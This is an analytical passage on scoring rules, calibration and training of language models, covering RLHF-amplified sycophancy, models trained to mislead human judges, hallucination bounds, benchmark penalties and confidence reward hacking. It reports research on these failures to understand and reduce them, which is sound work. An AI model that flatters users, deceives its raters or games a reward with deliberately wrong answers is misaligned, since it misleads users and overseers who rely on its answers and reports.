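For a report of 0.95, the Brier score is 0.0025 if the claim is true and 0.9025 if it is false. With both error rates at 0.1, the surrogate score is −0.11 if the raters accept the claim and 1.015 if they reject it. If the claim is true, they accept it nine times in ten, so the average surrogate score is 0.9 × (−0.11) + 0.1 × 1.015 = 0.0025, the same as the score from a perfect label. The average also matches the perfect-label score if the claim is false. The speaker therefore again does best by reporting her belief about the claim, even though nobody has checked whether it is true.

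The correction makes scores noisier. It multiplies the gap between the two possible scores for a claim by 1/(1 − *a* − *b*), which is 5 when both error rates are 0.4. It therefore takes many more claims to tell a good speaker from a lucky one. If the error rates add up to 1, raters accept false claims as often as true ones, and the formula divides by zero.

### Mistakes that all the raters share

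A developer can measure raters' error rates by giving them some claims whose truth is known. Liu and Chen also show how to estimate the rates from how often raters agree, assuming their mistakes are independent once the truth is fixed. That assumption fails if raters share misconceptions.

If 60 of 100 claims are true and 40 are false, and 30 of the false ones are popular misconceptions that every rater believes, raters who make no other mistakes will unanimously accept 90 claims and reject ten. Flawless raters judging 90 true claims and ten false ones would produce the same labels, so no calculation from the labels alone can distinguish the two cases. A developer who knew from another source that only 60 of the claims were true would know that some labels were wrong, but not which 30 to change. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions can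 also give raters a common bias, which is not removed by the usual quality control of checking whether raters agree.

Measuring the average error rate against known answers does not solve this problem either. These raters accept 30 of the 40 false claims, so *b* is 0.75 and *a* is 0. With those values, the surrogate score for an accepted claim equals the ordinary score for a true one. A speaker who recognises the popular misconceptions therefore scores best by stating every one of them with complete confidence. Raters would accept those claims whether they were true or false, so the relevant rate for them is 1 rather than 0.75, and no formula can recover from the label whether they are true.

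### From raters' choices to a reward

A reward model predicts which of two answers raters will prefer. In the common Bradley-Terry model, the probability that they prefer one answer to another is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the difference between the two answers' rewards. Developers fit the rewards by minimising the logarithmic score of these predictions. Because that score is strictly proper, a well-fitted reward model reproduces the raters' preferences, including any unrelated to truth.

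In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study how the next stage of training affects such a leaning. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy is agreeing with a user's false belief.) In their idealised version of this stage, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

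Suppose that, 60% of the time, raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief to one that corrects it. The agreeing answer then earns a reward 0.405 higher. If the model agreed with the user 30% of the time beforehand, it will agree 39% of the time when *β* is 1, 76% when *β* is 5 and 96% when *β* is 10. A proper score would have rewarded the model for forecasting a 60% chance that raters would choose the agreeing answer. Maximising the reward instead makes the model give that answer almost every time, even though raters only slightly favour it. If the model had never agreed with the false belief beforehand, it would still never agree at any of these values of *β*.

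A majority preference for agreement does not always make the model agree more often. Suppose a model has four equally likely agreeing answers. Raters prefer three of them to the correction 60% of the time, but the fourth is so blatant that they prefer it only 5% of the time. The fourth answer lowers the average reward for agreeing below the reward for correcting, so gentle training makes the model agree less often. Stronger training makes it agree more often, because the model stops giving the blatant answer and gives the other three instead.

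Shapira and colleagues checked for this bias in publicly available reward models. They added a user's wrong suggestion to each question, generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, and compared the average rewards. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, the selected answer became more likely to be sycophantic on the questions where agreement had the higher average reward, and less likely on the others.

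Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the first example, a penalty of 0.405 would cancel the effect exactly. To apply the correction, however, developers have to know which of the users' beliefs are false, and they cannot learn this from the raters' choices.

### Calibration before and after post-training

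OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model's calibration before and after post-training, the work developers do on a model after pretraining, which usually includes training on human preferences. On part of MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, the expected calibration error of the probabilities the model gave to options A to D rose from 0.007 to 0.074. The model became overconfident, while its average score on a set of exams barely changed, from 73.7% to 74.0%.

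That comparison does not isolate the effect of human preferences, because post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates the stages for one small model, Mistral-7B. The original model and a fine-tuned version were better calibrated than a version further trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preferences without a separate reward model. The paper's proposed explanation is that DPO, unlike the first two stages, does not minimise a proper score on the next word. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

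The chat format may explain some of the loss of calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies had tested instruction-tuned models only in that format, so they could not separate its effect from the effect of training. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), such models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies the same answer.

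*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly 13 versions of open models, from five lineages, favored their chosen answers to multiple-choice questions. Post-training increased the log-probability gap between the chosen answer and the runner-up by a factor of two to twenty, while accuracy changed by only a few percentage points on three of the four question sets. In the finished models, the typical probability of the chosen answer was between 0.89 and 1, well above the share of answers that were right. These models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, but post-training also made versions with up to 72 billion favor their answers more strongly.

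Reward models can also encourage language models to overstate their confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng and colleagues (2024) attached different confidence scores to the same answers and found that reward models tended to prefer the higher score whether or not the answer was good. Training on such a reward favors claiming high confidence in everything, whereas a proper score would heavily penalize each confident mistake.

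### Training that misleads raters

The formula for fallible labels treats the raters' error rates as fixed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training can raise them. In the study, people had three to ten minutes to judge models' answers to questions about long texts, or programs the models wrote to solve set problems. After training on a reward meant to stand for human approval, the models convinced the judges more often but did not get more answers right. The share of wrong answers that people accepted, *b* in the formula, rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

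This undermines surrogate scoring even when raters make independent mistakes. A developer who measured *b* before training would use the wrong correction afterwards, and measuring it again would help only until further training changed the answers. The researchers had not asked for deceptive answers, but the reward gave credit for being right only when the judges could tell.

### Agreeing with the user

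A user who reveals an opinion also reveals which answer is likely to please them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) tested five assistants of that time and found that all of them adapted their answers to the user's view. One assistant, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged it. The paper also analysed existing comparisons by human raters and found that they were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

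In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it, because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Small user trials before the release had gone well, though some expert testers felt something was slightly off. The user trials relied on the same kind of approval as the new reward, so they were a poor test of whether that reward had gone wrong. However, OpenAI had changed several things at once, and its explanation was a judgement made afterwards, not the result of a controlled experiment.

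Yao and colleagues' results suggest that approval is only part of the cause. When a prompt included a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B", even models that had only been pretrained shifted towards it, and they shifted further when it came from a professor than from a stranger described as usually wrong. That is a reasonable way to treat evidence, and the models had learned it from text alone. But when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers, while every post-trained version gave them up more often. Even on the fifth of questions where they had been most certain, the post-trained models abandoned between 6% and 52% of their correct answers.

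This sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning. In the Tülu 3 models, the fine-tuned version gave way most often and preference training then reduced the problem, but in the OLMo 2 models it grew at every stage. Training on approval can therefore strengthen sycophancy, as Shapira and colleagues' experiment shows, but training on example answers can also introduce it.

Current models are still sycophantic under pressure. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had an AI play a user who pressed for a particular answer over five messages, adapting to the model's replies. They ran 390 scenarios on each of eight models, and a second AI judged the conversations. Failure rates ranged from 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash), with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. Nearly all the failures came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed them. These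 rates do not estimate how often ordinary users meet the problem, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (one of the eight models) failed only one, kept that one. The results also do not show which stage of training was responsible.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, examined whether people still give lower ratings to the more accurate assistant. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, different sets of instructions. On questions that invite common misconceptions, with a simulated user arguing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time. The version without special instructions was right 59.6% of the time, and one told to agree and validate almost no matter what was right 8.7% of the time. The researchers then assigned about 400 people to one version each, half to discuss policy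 questions and half to get feedback on emails they had written. People rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the version without special instructions.

A developer who trained on those ratings would have steered away from the most accurate version. But more flattery did not always earn higher ratings, since the strongly sycophantic version did no better than the ordinary one. The participants also did not knowingly choose falsehoods. They were discussing opinions and polishing emails, which gave them little chance to observe accuracy, so a blunt manner may have mattered more to them.

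### What approval can measure

Approval is a better label when raters can check the claims. If raters with sources and enough time reject 2% of true claims and accept 5% of false ones, a belief of 0.6 leads to a best report of 0.608, a negligible distortion. Developers can make checking easier. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), for instance, collected quotations from web pages to support its answers, so that raters could compare each claim with a source. This helps only if the quotations are representative, because a model could learn to select quotations that make a wrong answer look right.

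Preference training has also reduced some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, although they are otherwise critical of how developers train and test models. OpenAI measured both a gain and a loss in truthfulness for InstructGPT (2022), an early model trained in this way. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, rose from 0.21 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.41 after preference training. On tasks where the answer should have used only the text provided, the original GPT-3 made things up 41% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning cut this to 8%, but preference training raised it to 17%. One possible reason is that raters recognise a well-known myth more easily than a small invented detail in a summary.

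Many qualities that people want in an answer can't be checked against an external fact. Whether an explanation is clear, or a reply to a grieving person is kind, depends on how people receive it, so their approval is itself the outcome. Pulipaka and colleagues scored such qualities separately, on 110 further scenarios in which a user shared feelings or personal circumstances. When they instructed the models to put accuracy first, Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its failures to respond properly to the person rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt that asked for both firmness and warmth reduced its sycophancy failures to 24.9% without making it colder. The researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere, but it shows that a model can become more truthful under pressure without losing the warmth that users value.

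## Do language models know when they are likely to be wrong?

In pretraining, developers adjust a language model to improve the logarithmic score of its predictions about text. That score is strictly proper, so the best prediction gives each possible next word a probability equal to how often writers use it at that point. If 30% of the texts that continue "The capital of Australia is" name Sydney, the ideal model gives Sydney 30%, although the capital is Canberra. Pretraining therefore calibrates a model's predictions about what people have written, and those predictions match the facts only where the writers were right.

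Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* why a good logarithmic score leads to calibration. Suppose a model gives a total probability of 30% to a group of statements that make up 40% of the text. Raising the probability of every statement in the group by the same small factor, and lowering the rest to compensate, would improve the average score. Once training reaches a point where no small adjustment improves the score, the two percentages must agree. The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. It also covers only the group of statements to which the model gives more than a certain probability, so it does not establish full calibration.

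GPT-4's small calibration error before post-training fits this account. Earlier evidence came from Kadavath and colleagues' 2022 paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which Kalai and colleagues cite for the finding that a model's answers and internal activity carry signals about whether it is right. Also in 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans published work on teaching models to state their uncertainty in words. Both 2022 papers used models several generations older than today's, so they are better evidence that such signals exist than of how well current models use them.

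### Calibrated models that make things up

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that a calibrated model will hallucinate even if its training text contains no errors.

Suppose a model's training text contains no information about a certain woman's birthday. The best the model can do is give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, which accurately reflects its ignorance. But if it answers with a single date, it will be wrong 364 times in 365, and the reader won't see that the model gave that date a probability of only about 0.3%.

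The general proof compares writing statements with sorting them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones, drawn from the training text, and half are plausible falsehoods chosen at random. A researcher can use any language model to sort them by accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of plausible falsehoods. If *V* is the number of valid statements, then

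share of falsehoods in what the model writes ≥ 2 × (share of statements sorted wrongly) − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *δ* is the model's miscalibration, the gap between the total probability it gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training text.

The factor of two appears in both kinds of sorting error, accepting a falsehood and rejecting a truth. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2*E*) of the test, but the model writes an accepted one with a probability above 1/*E*, more than twice as often. If the rejected truths make up 10% of the training text, they make up 5% of the test, but a calibrated model must still write statements from the rejected group about 10% of the time. Each truth in that group has a probability of at most 1/*E*, so together the truths account for no more than *V*/*E* of this, and nearly all the rest are false.

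The proof implies a minimum error rate for facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, a calibrated model will give wrong answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions. This follows from an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If each statement is removed in turn and treated as a new question, the remaining text lacks the answer only when that statement was the sole mention. The share of sole mentions therefore estimates how often a new question will concern someone whose birthday is not in the text.

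The "about" can hide a lot. With *s* for the share of sole mentions and *N* for the number of training examples, the full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

If *s* is 20%, each person has 364 possible wrong dates and the model is perfectly calibrated, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18.0% with a hundred million training examples but only 7.7% with a million. With ten thousand examples, no minimum above zero is guaranteed.

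The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated model whose error rate is close to *s*, so the rule cannot be much improved. This model memorises every answer in the training text. For anyone the text does not cover, it says "I don't know" as often as the text does and otherwise picks a date at random. If the writers gave a date 60% of the time, the model will invent one for about 60% of the people it knows nothing about. Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text therefore doesn't solve the problem, because they record what the writers didn't know, and a calibrated model reproduces how often they occur without connecting them to what is missing from its own training.

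The theorem about birthdays assumes that the facts are random and unrelated, that each can be written in only one way, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the training text answers. Kalai and colleagues call some of these assumptions unrealistic, but they expect real error rates to be higher when the assumptions don't hold.

Of the theorem's assumptions, calibration is the one a developer can drop. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood. It gives abstention a probability of 100% where the text in the example gives it 40%, so *δ* is 0.6 and the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 preprint describes a more useful exception, a program with a calculator and a database of known answers that abstains from everything else. Such systems are miscalibrated only in the sense that they don't reproduce the probabilities found in text.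 The theorem doesn't prevent a model from both abstaining when it should and stating accurate confidence in the answers it does give.

The rule about sole mentions does not explain every hallucination. Models have been notorious for inventing references to books and articles, yet publications tend to be mentioned in many places, so the rule predicts few errors about them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The rule also does not explain mistakes in counting letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, got the right answer by spelling the word out, which required no new facts.

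### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when its chance of being right is low. Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucination partly on the tests developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing is the best policy however unsure the model is. A model that gives a random date for an unknown birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining scores zero.

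"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential tests, chosen from four leaderboards consulted in 2025. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting uncertainty. These are GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, the hardest part of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, has an AI model grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors, so a made-up answer that looks helpful may score higher than an honest "I don't know".

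SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how accuracy can favor the less reliable model. Kalai and colleagues ran two of OpenAI's smaller models on it:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. Taking off even a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

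The survey is good evidence of how the tests work but weaker evidence that they cause hallucination. Ten tests are a small sample, and HELM, the source of one of the leaderboards, also includes tests outside its main list that accept "I don't know". No experiment compared developers who follow accuracy leaderboards with developers who don't. GPT-5-mini often abstains, which shows that a company can release a cautious model despite the leaderboards. Three of the four researchers have worked at OpenAI, and their account does not establish how much developers' own training choices contribute to hallucination.

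### The right price for a wrong answer

The usual remedy is to take off points for wrong answers. The Indian engineering entrance exam JEE has done so, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points and an abstention scores 0. A model with a probability *q* of being right expects *q* − (1 − *q*)*L* points if it answers. That is above zero only when *q* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). An examiner who wants answers only above a threshold of confidence *t* should therefore set

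*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The preprint's figure of 2 points at 0.75 is a misprint, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.) Giving 1 point for a right answer, *t* points (the threshold) for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentives. For example, if an abstention earns 0.75 points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

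A test with one threshold reveals little about confidence. At a threshold of 0.5, a model should answer if it is 55% sure or 95% sure, and the same answer earns the same score in either case. The examiner can learn more by scoring the answer at every threshold from 0 to 1. If the model's confidence is *c*, its answer counts at every threshold below *c*, and it abstains at every threshold above *c*.

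The penalties become enormous as *t* approaches 1, so the examiner gives each threshold a weight of 2(1 − *t*). At a threshold of *t*, a right answer then earns 2(1 − *t*) and a wrong one loses 2*t*. Adding these up over all the thresholds from 0 to *c* gives

score for a right answer = 1 − (1 − *c*)²

score for a wrong answer = −*c*²

In both cases this is the point for correctness, 1 or 0, minus the Brier score of the confidence. The weights do the same work as the evenly spread ticket prices that produced the Brier score earlier. If the model's real chance of being right is *q*, it expects

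*q*² − (*c* − *q*)²

For a given answer, the expected score is highest only when the stated confidence *c* equals *q*, the model's probability that the answer is correct, so the scoring rule is strictly proper for the confidence. If *q* is 80%, the expected score is 0.64 points when the stated confidence is 80% and 0.60 when it is 100%.

The rule also rewards the model for picking its best answer, because the expected score for honestly reported confidence, *q*², rises with *q*. A Brier score alone does not, because a model can get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence. Under the averaged rule, such answers score zero, the same as abstaining.

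An examiner can ask the model for *c* directly, or repeat the question with rising thresholds and note where the model stops answering. Kalai and colleagues define "behavioral calibration" as abstaining exactly when the chance of being right is below the stated threshold. To test for it, the examiner must tell the model the threshold, but the model doesn't have to write a probability.

### Putting the rule in the question

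In the published version of their proposal, Kalai and colleagues recommend "open-rubric" tests, in which each question comes with its scoring rule. The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use. A mistaken acronym usually does little harm, while a mistake about how many people an elevator can carry may do a great deal. If examiners don't disclose the penalty, two models with the same knowledge may rank differently depending on the penalty chosen, simply because one guesses more readily. Stating the penalty lets the same model guess when wrong answers aren't penalized and abstain when the penalty is high.

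When instructed to make its best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 98.5% of the SimpleQA questions and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini, which got 20.2% under the same instructions. The change also shows that GPT-5-mini's earlier abstentions were well placed. Without the instruction, it had answered 36.8% of the questions and got 43% of those right. Answering a further 61.7% added only 5.8 percentage points of right answers. If its accuracy on the first group stayed about the same, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it would otherwise have declined. In weather forecasting, this ability to separate the questions it could answer from those it couldn't would be called good discrimination.

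The main experiment, run in February 2026, tested a simple method for reducing hallucinations on four larger models. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained. In the following table, each arrow points from a model's ordinary score to its score with the method. Where there is a penalty, it is 1 point for each wrong answer.

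| | No penalty, rule not stated | Penalty, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

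When the rule is unstated, the method lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy has a reason to reject it. But the method withholds mostly wrong answers, which makes disagreement between two attempts a useful warning sign. A model's share of wrong answers equals its first score minus its penalised score. For GPT-5, the method reduces that share from 44% to 14% and the share of right answers from 49% to 42%, so about four in five of the withheld answers were wrong. For the other three models, the figure is between about two-thirds and three-quarters.

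When the scoring rule is stated, the method improves every score in the table. However, the gain in accuracy under the rule with no penalty is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from a different procedure. Abstaining is pointless under that rule, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. They did not test this procedure with the rule unstated. The result still shows that a system told the rule can adapt its method to it, which a system that is not told cannot do.

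Stating a penalty of 1 also raised every model's ordinary score under that penalty, in Grok 4's case from 0.02 to 0.22. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the consistency check, so they would have done better by never answering. Under the instructions for a penalty of 9, answering was worthwhile only above 90% confidence, so a well-calibrated model would have been right on more than 90% of the questions it answered. The negative scores mean that all four were right on fewer than 90%. The models generally abstained more as the confidence threshold rose, but not nearly enough. They could partly tell good answers from bad ones, but they overestimated how likely the good ones were to be right.

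Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use. A model could also learn to be careful only when a question mentions a penalty. The experiment shows that stating the rule can make a particular safeguard look worth adopting on SimpleQA. It involved no training and did not measure whether open-rubric scores predict how often a model misleads people who ask plain questions. It also does not show whether stating the rule would lead companies to build more reliable models.

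### Confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 expert-level questions, written after leading models had come close to perfect scores on many older tests. Besides accuracy, it reports a calibration error based on the confidence that each model states in its answers. When Kalai and colleagues consulted the results in mid-2025, no model had reached 30% accuracy and most had calibration errors above 70%. A model that claimed 95% confidence in every answer and got 20% of them right would have a calibration error of 75%. Developers have since replaced those models several times, so these figures show how severe the problem was then and don't measure the systems of late 2026.

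A low calibration error does not prove that a model avoids falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly with 0% confidence and have no calibration error. A model that answered every question correctly with 0% confidence would have an error of 100%. The averaged threshold score gives both models 0, because neither offers an answer that a user would have reason to act on. A model that is right and confident scores 1.

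### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a large test that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote them from authoritative sources. One question is about the energy content of a ton of coal coke, to one decimal place. The models have no search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second AI model compares each answer with the reference answer and marks it right, partly right, wrong or not attempted.

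The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Each wrong answer therefore carries a 1-point penalty, so a model should answer when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. However, the instructions do not include this threshold, and a model that reasonably took "confident" to mean 90% would lose points by being more careful than the scoring rule requires.

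At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and a program that abstained from every question would have ranked fourth. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but answered about 49% of the questions wrongly and so scored about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, because it answered 36% of the questions correctly and about 31% wrongly.

The top score rose quickly in 2026. In April, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 33. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but came third with a score of 20, which means it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly. By September, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page.

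In October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so later scores are not comparable with earlier ones. On the new set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Across 86 models, scores on the published questions are almost identical to scores on the private ones, which suggests that the leading models have not simply memorised the published questions.

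Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and its score of 46 implies that it answered another 22% wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59% right and about 5% wrong, and left more than a third unanswered or only partly answered. The next table shows how many points per 100 questions the same answers would earn under other penalties.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
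|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 18 | −130 |

These figures are approximate because the published percentages are rounded. Claude Fable 5.1 gives more correct answers, so someone who can easily check them may prefer it, but someone who can't has good reason to prefer Gemini 4 Carbon. The larger penalties are unfair to both models in one respect, because nobody told the models about them, and they might have abstained more often if told. The experiment with stated penalties suggests that they would have, but it used older models.

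Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. It gives Gemini 4 Argon the lowest rate, 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon the next lowest, 11%. Claude Fable 5.1's other figures imply a rate of about 69%. This differs from the chance that an answer is wrong, which for Claude Fable 5.1 is about one in four among the answers marked right or wrong.

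A model can have a low hallucination rate because it seldom answers. In September the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. Gemini 4 Argon does not have one of the three highest net scores, which implies that it got fewer than half of the questions right. A model with excellent judgement can also have a high rate. Suppose a model has exactly a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 questions. With a penalty of 1, it should answer all of them. It would get about 60 right and 40 wrong, for a score of 20, and its hallucination rate would be 100% because it never abstained.

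How the questions were chosen affects any conclusion about confidence. Jackson and colleagues tested their questions on models from many companies and used the results to make the set hard enough. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 80% confidence and gets 800 right. If the test's designers then discard 700 of those 800 questions as too easy, the model will be right on only 100 of the remaining 300 and will look badly overconfident. Dawid rules out this kind of selection by requiring an examiner to choose the days before knowing their weather. Choosing questions by testing them on models other than the one being graded reduces the effect, but the same questions are often easy for different models. Humanity's Last Exam, which also aims to be hard for leading models, probably exaggerates overconfidence for the same reason.

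A single penalised score also combines a model's factual accuracy with its ability to recognise when it is likely to be wrong. A model can raise its score by learning more facts, guessing less, or choosing more carefully when to guess. To separate these effects, an examiner would have to make the model answer every question, record its confidence in each answer, and check whether the answers it would have withheld were mostly wrong. GPT-5-mini's two runs on SimpleQA come close to such a test, but the published AA-Omniscience figures do not include one. Those figures also describe models without search. A product that can look up the coal figure may answer correctly where the same model without search should abstain, though it will still need to recognise when its search has failed.

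Artificial Analysis has begun to do what Kalai and colleagues asked for. In September 2026, its general index of model intelligence included AA-Omniscience as one of ten tests, so developers who wanted a high ranking had some reason to train their models to admit when they didn't know.

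## Can a proper score be used to train a language model?

A test that penalises confident mistakes gives developers a reason to train more cautious models. They can also use the test's score as the reward in training. For questions with known answers, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This encourages guessing, as an accuracy test does, and ignores the model's stated confidence.

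In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) add a penalty for misjudged confidence, a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, answers it and states a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. It earns a point if the answer is right, and it loses the Brier score of its confidence whether the answer is right or wrong. This reward is the same rule that comes from averaging the penalty for wrong answers over every confidence threshold.

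### Deliberate errors

If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the point for correctness adds *p* to the reward on average, and the Brier score subtracts *p*(1 − *p*) on average if the model honestly states *p* as its confidence. The best expected reward is therefore *p*², which is always higher for a likelier answer. For example, it is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and 0.09 for one with a 30% chance.

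If the developer removes the point for correctness and rewards the Brier score alone, the best expected reward for an answer with probability *p* of being correct is −*p*(1 − *p*). This is zero when *p* is 0 or 1, so a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores as well as a correct answer given with full confidence. The wrong answer also scores better on average than any answer the model is unsure of, since even one that is 90% likely to be right has an expected reward of at most −0.09.

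Keeping the point for a correct answer does not help if the Brier penalty is too heavy. If the penalty is doubled, the best expected reward is 2*p*² − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the answer is correct. This is negative when *p* is between 0 and 0.5, so on those questions the model gets a higher reward, 0, by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence.

Best expected reward under each rule:

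| Chance of being right | Correctness minus Brier | Brier alone | Correctness minus twice Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence is a way of abstaining. It doesn't mislead a user who sees the confidence, but the user loses an answer that might have had a 45% chance of being right. The model also gets less practice. Damani and colleagues point out that a model rewarded for abstaining may stop attempting hard questions, and then it cannot get better at them.

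Tan and colleagues call this problem "confidence reward hacking" and work out which rewards prevent it. They allow any reward *f*(*c*) for a right answer and *g*(*c*) for a wrong one. Higher confidence must raise *f* and lower *g*, reporting confidence honestly must give the highest expected reward, and that expected reward must rise with the chance of being right.

The last requirement need only be checked at zero confidence. As *p* rises, the best expected reward changes at the rate *f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*), the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer at confidence *p*. This difference is smallest at zero confidence, because *f* rises with confidence and *g* falls. The requirement therefore holds if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at zero confidence. Under RLCR both earn 0. With the Brier term doubled, the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one 0,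 so the requirement fails.

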